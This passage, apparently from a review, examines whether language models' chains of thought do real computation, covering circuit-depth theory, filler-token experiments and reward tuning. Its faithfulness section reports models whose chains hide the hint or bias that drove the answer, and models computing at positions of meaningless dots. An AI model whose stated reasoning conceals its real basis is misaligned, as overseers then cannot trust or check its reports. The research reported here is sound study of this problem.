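All three models gained between 54 and 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests. Kurtulush grouped the word problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. Without a chain, the larger Qwen model solved 54.2% of the one-step problems, 18.0% of those with four to six steps and 7.1% of those with seven or more. With a chain, it solved over 90% of each group. The last group had only 14 problems, so 7.1% is one correct answer, but the other groups were large enough to show a clear decline.

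The models could have memorized some answers from their training data. Kurtulush tested for this with problems that had the same structure but different names and numbers. Every model still gained 59 to 66 points from a chain.

One would expect these results if a single pass runs out of serial steps. But longer problems also need more total computation, and a chain provides both extra serial steps and extra computation. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. The study's theoretical labels don't help separate them either. It classes the mathematics tests as "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P, but such classes describe problems whose inputs can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. Kurtulush also points out that the theorem by Chen and colleagues that inspired the study would apply to these models only if a prompt had more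 than 10^(10^34) tokens.

On HumanEval, the smaller Qwen model scored 45.7% with a chain and 74.4% without one. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. This comparison differs from the others because the models could write up to 256 tokens of program even without a chain.

Kurtulush predicted that chains of thought would reduce scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which supposedly need little depth, but the chains made almost no difference. The models may have seen many of these questions in training, so this result is weak evidence about depth.

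The study also makes a mistake about parity. Citing Hahn, Kurtulush writes that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", but Hahn's proof covers only hard attention, and the tested models use softmax. The claim does hold for constant precision if strings can be of any length, but that result doesn't apply to short exam questions. The claim also conflicts with the study's own classification, which describes ARC-Challenge as a form of parity and places it in TC0. If transformers couldn't compute parity at all, models should fail such a test without a chain of thought, yet the tested models scored between 82% and 95%. The parity label is itself doubtful, because another language model that Kurtulush used as a check agreed with it for only 1.5% of the ARC questions. The measured scores don't depend on the claim about parity.

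## Whether the generated text does the computing

Kurtulush found that language models do much better at mathematics with a chain of thought, but we can't tell from the scores what the words contribute. The words may carry results from one pass to the next, as the written orders do in the cup puzzle. Or the model may work out its answer in its hidden layers, and the words may only accompany that work. Sceptics point out that a chain can leave out the real reason for an answer, that answers can stay the same when the chain is shortened, and that meaningless text can raise scores.

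### Chains that leave out the real reason

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps actually produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with prompts whose worked examples were biased towards a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's answer followed the bias, but its chain gave a different explanation and never mentioned the biased examples.

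In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by putting hints into the prompts of reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long chains. The models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time in some settings, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), but much more often in others. Models can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that on ordinary test questions, a model may give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on these questions, but not entirely faithful.

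These results are strong evidence against reading a chain as a full explanation, but weaker evidence that the text has no effect on the answer. Suppose a hint steers a model towards option C, the model writes an argument for C, and the last pass reads that argument and picks C. The chain leaves out the real reason, but the answer may still depend on the chain. A hint also supplies the answer, so the test can't show how the chain would have contributed if the model had needed to calculate it.

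### Cutting chains short and adding mistakes

A more direct test is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a model of 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 chains per question, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left. In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

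In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the first model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the chain led to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the first model chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or added the mistake.

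| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On school science, the model's answers hardly depended on the chain of thought, but the model could already answer 96% of those questions without it. On algebra, where the chain helped most, the answers often depended on it. On LogiQA, however, the answers depended on the chain even though it hardly improved accuracy.

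Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-weight model more often than that of the 175-billion-weight model. On separate addition problems, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. This fits the depth argument, since written steps help a model less if it can solve the problem in one pass.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains of thought with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over answering at once. Paraphrasing the chains made little difference, so the exact wording probably encoded no hidden information that helped. For this model, at least, the benefit came from the meaning of the text.

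### Filler and pause tokens

Later experiments found that meaningless tokens can help. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-weight model with a special "pause" token. They inserted the token at random places in the training text, then added 10 or 50 copies before each answer. The model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but by only one point, to 8.5%, on the word problems of GSM8K. When the pauses appeared only in the last stage of training, the gains were smaller, and the GSM8K score fell.

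Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task to show how dots can help. The model gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring tens. Take the numbers 05, 75, 22 and 13. They form six pairs, so six dots are enough:

1. In one layer, each dot adds up its own pair. The dot for 75 and 22 gets 97.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a number that turns its sum into 00. For 97 this is 13, because 9 + 1 and 7 + 3 both end in 0.
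3. The last position checks whether any dot has found such a number, and the model answers "True".

A four-layer model given twelve three-digit numbers reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, even though the model without dots trained for five times as many steps.

Dots can also help when the question comes at the end of a long text, because the model can go over the text again at the positions after the question. On a task of this kind, accuracy was 79% without extra tokens, 94% with filler and 95% with a real chain of thought.

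To get the models to learn to use dots, Pfau and colleagues had to mix in training examples with written pair sums, which a network can compute in parallel. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one that answered at once. When the written examples contained steps that depended on earlier steps, eight of nine training runs failed to use the dots.

The researchers therefore doubted that the language models of 2024 would benefit from filler, but some newer ones do. Brauer and colleagues describe tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In their own tests, adding dots or similar filler after the question raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, which had no special training with filler, from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died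 plus 93?" its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Filler before the question didn't help.

They also showed that the model was using the dots' positions. For the questions about a fact plus a number, they copied the keys and values stored above the dots for one question into the model's run on another. The first question's answer moved from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. A model can therefore calculate at the positions of a row of dots, which is the best evidence that a chain's words need not describe the calculation being done.

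### Why filler adds width and not depth

Each dot gives the network another set of vectors to work with, so it can do more in parallel. Dots don't let the network take more steps in sequence, because the token that enters layer 1 is another dot, whatever the higher layers have worked out. When the model writes out the order of the cups instead, the latest result goes back into layer 1.

In circuit terms, a question followed by dots is a longer input to one pass. Pfau and colleagues point out that the calculation still fits inside TC0 if the number of dots grows as any fixed power of the question's length. They think dots probably extend what a transformer can do within TC0, because their number-matching task seems too hard for one pass without dots.

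Brauer and colleagues looked for this difference inside DeepSeek V3 with a "logit lens", which applies the network's final scoring step to vectors from earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. When the model solved equations with dots in place of written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in a deeper layer than the one before. The order was the same as without dots, but the values were spread across the dots' positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The calculation with dots therefore looked more like a single pass through the layers, spread over many positions, than a chain of thought.

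### Necessary, faithful and readable

Researchers sometimes treat three properties of a chain as one. A chain is necessary if the model can't get the answer without its content, faithful if it describes the process that led to the answer, and readable if a person can understand it. It can have one of these properties without the others:

- A model could name the 120 orders of the cups with arbitrary symbols. Its chain would be necessary for a long list of moves, but nobody without the key could read it.
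- A model may know 7 + 5 at once and also describe correctly how it got the answer. This chain is faithful and readable, but the model didn't need it.
- A persuasive argument that leaves out a hint is readable but not faithful. The answer may still depend on it.

Some common tests of faithfulness measure whether the answer depends on the chain, which is a different property. *CASE* (2026) replaces chains with dots and counts the answers that change as a measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint, uses a similar test. A chain that accurately describes how a model did an easy sum would fail these tests, because the model would give the same answer without it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a related objection, that existing faithfulness tests measure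 whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside.

### The ceiling of a task

In *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026), He, Fan and colleagues present a theory of when chains are necessary. They ask how well any transformer, however trained, could do on a task without the content of its chain. They call a circuit shallow if it meets the limits of TC0, which include constant depth. Such a circuit can compute one forward pass or any fixed number of passes.

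The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs *x* of length *n* with correct answers *y*(*x*), depth *d* and size *n*^*s*, it is

ceiling_*n*(*d*, *s*) = max_*C* Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)]

where *C* ranges over all circuits, including randomised ones, with at most that depth and size. The definition has to fix *d* and *s* before *n* grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table.

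Tasks can be serial to three degrees:

- Inherently serial: every shallow circuit fails on some inputs, though these may be very rare.
- Average-case serial: every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of long inputs.
- Maximally serial: on long inputs, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

The cups and the 60-mark dial illustrate the differences when all lists of moves are equally likely:

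| Task | Guessing | Ceiling on long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 marks | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Five-mark dial combined with even-swap rearrangements of four cups | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Five cups, all rearrangements | 1/120 | About 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| Five cups, even-swap rearrangements only | 1/60 | About 1/60 | Maximally serial |

When a problem allows every rearrangement of five items, a shallow circuit can count the ones that take an odd number of swaps. This rules out half the possible final orders and doubles the circuit's chance of guessing correctly. The shortcut doesn't help when the problem allows only rearrangements that take an even number of swaps (the group A5).

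The degree also depends on which lists are common. If almost every list contains at most three moves that change anything, a shallow circuit can find those moves and combine them. The A5 task is still inherently serial in that case, because the circuit fails on some rare lists, but the task's ceiling is close to 1.

### The conjecture behind the cups

The ceilings for five cups depend on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. By itself, the conjecture implies only that a shallow circuit fails on some lists. The ceilings require the stronger result that the circuit does no better than guessing on average. To derive this from the conjecture, He and colleagues build on 2013 work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola.

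Suppose a circuit did slightly better than 1/60 on random lists. To solve a particular list with it, insert a random rearrangement and its reversal between each pair of neighbouring moves, and add another random rearrangement at each end. Then merge each move with the rearrangements next to it, so that the list keeps its original length. The disguised list is random, so the circuit's advantage applies to it. Undoing the two end rearrangements in a correct answer gives the effect of the original list.

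A larger circuit can do this many times in parallel, count the answers, and compare the counts with a stored table of the errors the first circuit tends to make. For A5, only the correct answer fits the table. The larger circuit is still shallow but solves every list, which contradicts the conjecture.

The proof assumes a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. The usual version requires them to fail only at infinitely many lengths, and under that version the ceiling holds at infinitely many lengths.

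At constant precision, parity again gives a limit that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Complexity theorists have proved that AC0 circuits can do barely better than chance at computing the parity of long random strings.

### Necessity, depth and locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about transformers that have a fixed number of layers and log precision and read texts of polynomial length. The theorems hold for any weights, so they apply however a model is trained.

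**Necessity.** Let a model write its chain as usual, then replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots, random tokens or a repetition of the question. On every task,

accuracy after erasing ≤ ceiling

The answer now depends only on the question and the replacement text. One shallow circuit can produce that text and another can imitate the model's last pass, so together they form a shallow circuit, which can't exceed the ceiling. The long chain the model wrote earlier can't affect the answer, because it has been erased and the network recomputes the stored keys and values from the new text.

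**Depth.** Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write the same chains as the model, using only the question. Its imitation error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of chains, averaged over questions. It is 0 if they write the same chains equally often and 1 if their chains never overlap. The theorem states that

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ imitation error

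To prove this, He and colleagues give the imitator's chains to the model. Its accuracy can fall by at most the imitation error, but by the necessity theorem the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. A model that always solves the A5 task therefore writes chains that a shallow circuit can imitate only with an error of nearly 59/60. A fixed number of tokens can't be enough for such a model, because a shallow circuit could produce them. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the number must grow, but He and colleagues conjecture that it must be at least proportional to *n*/log *n*.

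Once the chain of thought is complete, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the model's last forward pass is such a circuit. All the serial work beyond one pass must therefore happen while the model writes the chain, although the answer need not appear in the chain word for word.

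### Small models on the cup puzzle

Small transformers trained from scratch behaved much as the necessity theorem predicts. With a written chain of running results, four-layer models solved the A5 task perfectly on lists of up to 128 moves. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (0.0167).

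The models still needed their written chains after reinforcement learning. The researchers partly trained models on chains for lists of 32 moves, then used three reinforcement learning methods that rewarded only correct final answers. Final accuracy was 0.71 to 0.80 with the chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

Among models trained to give the running result at every position without writing anything, those with two layers could track about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Each doubling of the layers made the longest list a model could track almost four times as long, but every model still had a limit.

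Two findings don't follow from the theorems. First, models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. This was probably a failure of training, because a four-layer model can combine far more than two moves in a pass. Second, erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on the 60-mark dial, where the ceiling is 1. These models had learned to rely on their chains even though a shallow solution existed, so a drop in accuracy after erasing shows that a particular model used its chain but doesn't show that the task is serial.

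### Reasoning models on the same puzzle

He and colleagues then gave the A5 task to Alibaba's Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Each prompt included the tables for looking up the result of every rotation. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, did as follows:

| Number of rotations | With its chain | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 1% |
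| 6 | 37% | 2% |
| 8 | 29% | 1% |
| 16 | 4% | 2% |

The model needed its chain, but with 16 rotations it failed even with the full chain. The researchers present the decline as an example of the depth theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Sixteen table lookups can fit into far fewer than the 2,048 tokens available, and the model did just as badly on the dial with 16 moves, where the ceiling is 1. More likely, the chain gave the model enough depth, but the model made mistakes or ran out of tokens before finishing.

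On the dial too, replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop there and say they were wrong. The models worked through the moves one at a time instead of using the shortcut.

### Erasing and shuffling mathematical reasoning

The researchers let four reasoning models finish their chains of thought on mathematics problems, then changed the chains and forced the models to answer immediately. Three were smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The fourth was Qwen3-32B. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-32B's scores fell by 82 and 69 points on two different years of the AIME, a harder American competition.

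Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose gradually as it was given more of its chain of thought, from 13% with the first quarter to 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The part it was given already contained the correct answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The model therefore seems to have worked towards its answers as it wrote, since it could have answered much earlier if it hadn't needed the chain.

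Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. The model had already done the work by then, and the last pass only had to find the sentence with the answer, so the small drop doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens lowered scores about as much as erasing everything, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

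He and colleagues attribute this damage to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But they also prove that two transformers can write identical chains and respond differently when the tokens are shuffled, with one still answering perfectly and the other doing little better than guessing. A drop after shuffling may therefore reflect only how a model reads disordered text. High accuracy after shuffling is more informative, because it shows that the answer was still readable.

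Models the researchers had trained further with rewards showed much the same pattern, although one lost 9 points when they shuffled its sentences. They left out three of the 22 trained versions because the forced answer did not depend on the chain.

### Growing inputs and fixed benchmarks

The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, but MATH-500 is a fixed set of 500 problems. A shallow circuit could score 100% by storing the 500 answers in a table, so the best score a shallow circuit can get on this set is not evidence about whether mathematics requires serial computation. Even if somebody defined a growing family of such problems, the best score a shallow circuit could get on it would be unknown.

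The four models' scores of 13% to 33% on MATH-500 after erasing therefore apply only to those models when they are forced to answer. A model with more layers, or one trained to answer immediately, might score higher. Filler might also raise scores on some short problems, as it did for DeepSeek V3 on equations, because short problems may fit within the depth of one pass.

The theorems show that no training will let a model with a fixed number of layers solve ever longer versions of a maximally serial task in a single pass, without a chain.

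Tests on problems of adjustable length would therefore be more informative than a single score on a fixed set. Boman proposes giving a model the same question with each of four texts in turn: the model's own chain, a correct chain from elsewhere, a slightly corrupted chain, and an irrelevant text of equal length. Each result is then compared with a direct answer. Repeating this on increasingly long lists of moves, with the dial as a control, would help separate a model's habit of relying on its chain from a need for the chain that grows with the task.

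## Whether tuning teaches use of the loop or selects what the model already did

A model may depend on its chain of thought without having learned from tuning how to use one. Those who argue for a difference in kind say that training that scores a model's own answers teaches it to write text that helps its later steps. Sceptics reply that this training only makes the model do more often what the base model already did sometimes. The training formula gives some support to both views.

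### One update on two chains

In training with outcome rewards, the model writes a chain and an answer *y* to a question *x*, and a checker gives the whole text one score *R*, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the weights in the direction

E[(R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The baseline *b* is usually the average score on the question, and E is the average over the model's own samples. This formula, called the policy gradient, adds up the same kind of terms as next-token training, but multiplies each text's terms by its score minus the baseline.

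Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this kind of training with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One of their examples gives 25, 30, 3 and 4, with a target of 32. Suppose that a model writes these two chains:

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 30 − 25 = 5. 5 × 4 = 20. 20 + 3 = 23. | 30 − 25 = 5. 5 × 4 = 20. 20 + 3 = 23. |
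| Continuation | Answer: (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 | Too low. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 |
| *R* | 0 | 1 |
| *R* − *b* | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The update pushes the probability of every token in chain B up and every token in chain A down. In the shared beginning the two pushes cancel, because the tokens and the text before them are identical. The chains first differ after "23.", where A continues with "Answer" and B with "Too". Suppose the model gave these words probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the update moves their scores 0.2 closer together, the odds of "Too" grow by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, and its probability rises from 10% to 12%. After many such updates, the model checks routinely.

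The formula doesn't identify which words caused the success. If chain B had also contained a pointless remark, the update would have made that remark more likely too. This effect averages out only over many samples, because pointless remarks appear about as often in failed chains as in successful ones.

If both chains had failed, both scores would have equalled the baseline and the update would have been zero. A model therefore gets no training signal from a question it never answers correctly, and sceptics base much of their case on this.

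### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence that tuning teaches a new skill comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with outcome rewards and no supervised tuning. They prompted the model to reason before answering, but rewarded only the final answer and the format, leaving the reasoning unconstrained.

Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one answer in 16 is right, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect.

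During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The responses grew steadily longer and included more checking and alternative approaches. An intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" in the middle of an algebra problem and went back over its steps. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at this stage. After 8,200 training steps, the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and response length jumped.

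Nobody showed the model examples of checking or backtracking during tuning, so a reward for the final answer was enough to make it write longer chains and do better. We would expect this if such a reward favours using the loop. But longer chains don't necessarily contain more steps that build on each other, because a model can use the extra tokens for separate attempts. The base model also solved some of the problems before any reward training, so the rise in its score doesn't show whether training created the checking and backtracking or made existing habits more common.

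### Where checking and backtracking come from

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the source of these habits by giving two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reward training. Both scored low on Countdown at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it began to check its results and abandon failing attempts more often. Llama hardly did either during training.

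Before the training, Qwen showed four useful behaviours more often than Llama did: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers first tuned Llama on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained the behaviours. After this "priming", the same reward training brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond.

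Llama did just as well when all the solutions in the priming chains were wrong, as long as the chains showed the right behaviours. Chains filled with placeholder tokens left it at about 30% to 35%, so writing longer answers did not help by itself. When the priming chains contained all four behaviours, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

These experiments support much of what the sceptics claim. Reward training alone didn't teach Llama to backtrack; it needed examples first. Further next-token training on web pages about mathematics, filtered for the same behaviours, also enabled Llama to match Qwen's progress, so the examples didn't have to come from another model's Countdown chains. A base model can therefore pick up these habits by imitation, just as it picks up written steps.

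But the wrong solutions in the priming chains could not have taught Llama how to win the game. The model had to learn from the rewards when to check, when to give up on an attempt and which attempt to try next. The rewards also changed the habit to suit the game. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen later stopped making remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

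### How a reward makes rare chains common

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of this process in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained transformers to find the parity of *d* bits. A share *p* of the training examples gave the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer.

The transformers soon learned to write correct long chains. They couldn't learn to compute the parity in one step, so their short answers were guesses. They also reproduced the mixture, writing a long chain with probability *p*. When the researchers drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, its accuracy was therefore

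p + (1 − p)/2

which is 62.5% for *p* = 0.25. If the program always took the most probable token, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The reason lies in the second token. After the model has written the first bit, which may be the start of a chain or a short answer, the probabilities are

continue: 2p/(1 + p)

stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Stopping is more likely whenever *p* is below 1/3, so the model always stops after the first bit and never uses the perfect method it has learned.

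Outcome rewards change this quickly. Long chains are always right and short answers are right half the time, so training only on the correct answers raises the share of long chains from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This doubles their odds each round. If one example in 100 is a long chain, the odds start at 1 to 99. After six rounds they are 64 to 99, a share of 39%, and the model starts to write long chains every time.

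Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a series of linear predictors with a reward that checks the entire chain. Transformers behaved similarly. With 50 bits and *p* = 0.25, models still guessed after training on more than ten million examples. Brief reward training then raised their accuracy to 100% as their answers grew from one token to 50. If reward training began before the model had learned the steps, it could make the answers longer without making them right.

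Parity doesn't need a deep network, though. As Tsilivis and colleagues stress, their models failed before the reward training because they had too few examples, and more layers would not have helped. Their theory therefore explains why training favours a chain that is easier to learn than a direct answer, but it doesn't show that rewards teach a model to use more depth than a single pass has.

In later tests on deeper tasks, a model that multiplied five-digit numbers went from nearly 0% accuracy to nearly 100% after reward training, although only a quarter of its examples had shown the working. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the model never learned to write correct steps, so reward training had none to reinforce.

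### Giving the base model more attempts

If rewards mainly make rare successes common, a base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts has a pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. How capable the model appears therefore depends heavily on how many attempts it gets.

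This is how a tuned model can be ahead on the first attempt and behind later. Take two problems and suppose that tuning makes a model very good at one of them but stops it from ever solving the other:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| Tuned model | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossovers of this kind in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The tuned models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on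 the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Many of the extra successes could have been lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME they could judge only six problems per model, and found valid chains for five of the base model's and four of the tuned model's. The same crossover appears in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

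*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 random attempts. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring was lenient about format.

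Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the tuned models' chains were already present in the base models' output. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text *y* of *T* tokens is to a model:

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t) )

The tuned model's chains had low perplexity for the base model, about as low as the base model's own most typical chains. This comparison used only two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a few decisive ones. In a chain of 5,000 tokens, five decisive tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each would raise the perplexity by less than 1%, yet they would make the base model 10^15 times less likely to write the chain than if it had been sure of them.

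In distillation, a different kind of tuning, a model learns to predict chains that a stronger model has written. A Qwen model tuned this way on DeepSeek-R1's chains did stay well above its base model at every *k*. This result is awkward for the argument about tuning, because distillation is next-token training on supplied text. On this evidence, supplied text is the better source of new methods, and rewards mostly make a model use methods it already has.

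### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when they are trained with scores unrelated to their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct scores raised it by 29.1 points.

The policy gradient can't explain this, because if the score is a coin toss, *R* − *b* is positive as often as it is negative whatever the model writes, and the pushes on each token cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues found a possible explanation in a safeguard called clipping, which stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can move only as far as 40% or 60% before further pushes lose their effect. For a token at 90%, the limits are 72% and 108%. A probability can't reach 108%,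 so only the lower limit can stop a push, and likely tokens tend to become more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it cannot run, a habit that suits mathematics problems. Training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same training often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which presumably lacked a habit that was both common and useful.

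*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes instead that Qwen had seen the test in its training data and random rewards helped it retrieve the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. On new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the clipping account, arguing that the effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. According to the review, the question is still open.

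The prompt may also account for part of tuning's effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to a version of OLMo 2 while it answered strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics question.

Random rewards can't carry information about how to solve a problem, so any gain they produce must come from the model or its prompt. Such gains are a good reason to distrust a higher score on an old benchmark as proof of a new ability, especially for Qwen models. They don't show that training with correct rewards teaches nothing, because correct rewards gave larger gains and also worked on the new arithmetic problems. A model's reliance on its chain doesn't show whether tuning taught it to use the chain, since He and colleagues found the same losses from erasing chains after training with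 random rewards.

### Problems that the base model doesn't solve

The sceptics' argument would be weaker if a tuned model solved problems that its base model could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts. ProRL, a 2025 paper, claimed such cases after unusually long reward training. Researchers have looked for more in experiments from 2026, some of which used tasks where they can check every step.

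Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew all of its training data. A rule of the grammar might turn *b* into *dff*, and the model could apply it in either direction. The training text applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the hardest test problems one rule at a time took several more steps than this limit allowed.

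The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps. With the rules *ae* → *c* and *bc* → *a*, for example, it could go straight from *bae* to *a*. These combined steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the single steps at about 12,500. The model later reused the same combinations in other problems.

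The comparison with a simpler method shows how the rewards did this. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate its own successful chains, and training throws the failures away. If a successful chain contains an invalid step that did no harm, the model learns that step too. GRPO also uses the failures. For a group of *G* chains with *n* successes, suppose that some kind of step occurs in *k*⁺ successes and *k*⁻ failures. GRPO then makes it more or less common in proportion to

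k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures. The difference between its rates in successes and failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer, while rejection fine-tuning copies it from the two successes that contain it. In the experiment, both methods led the model to try many shortcuts, but only GRPO filtered out most of the invalid ones.

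Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. This is strong evidence that training with rewards can combine old parts into new procedures. But the model learned to do more with each token, and a base model with a higher token limit could have finished the hard strings one step at a time. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model learning to use longer chains.

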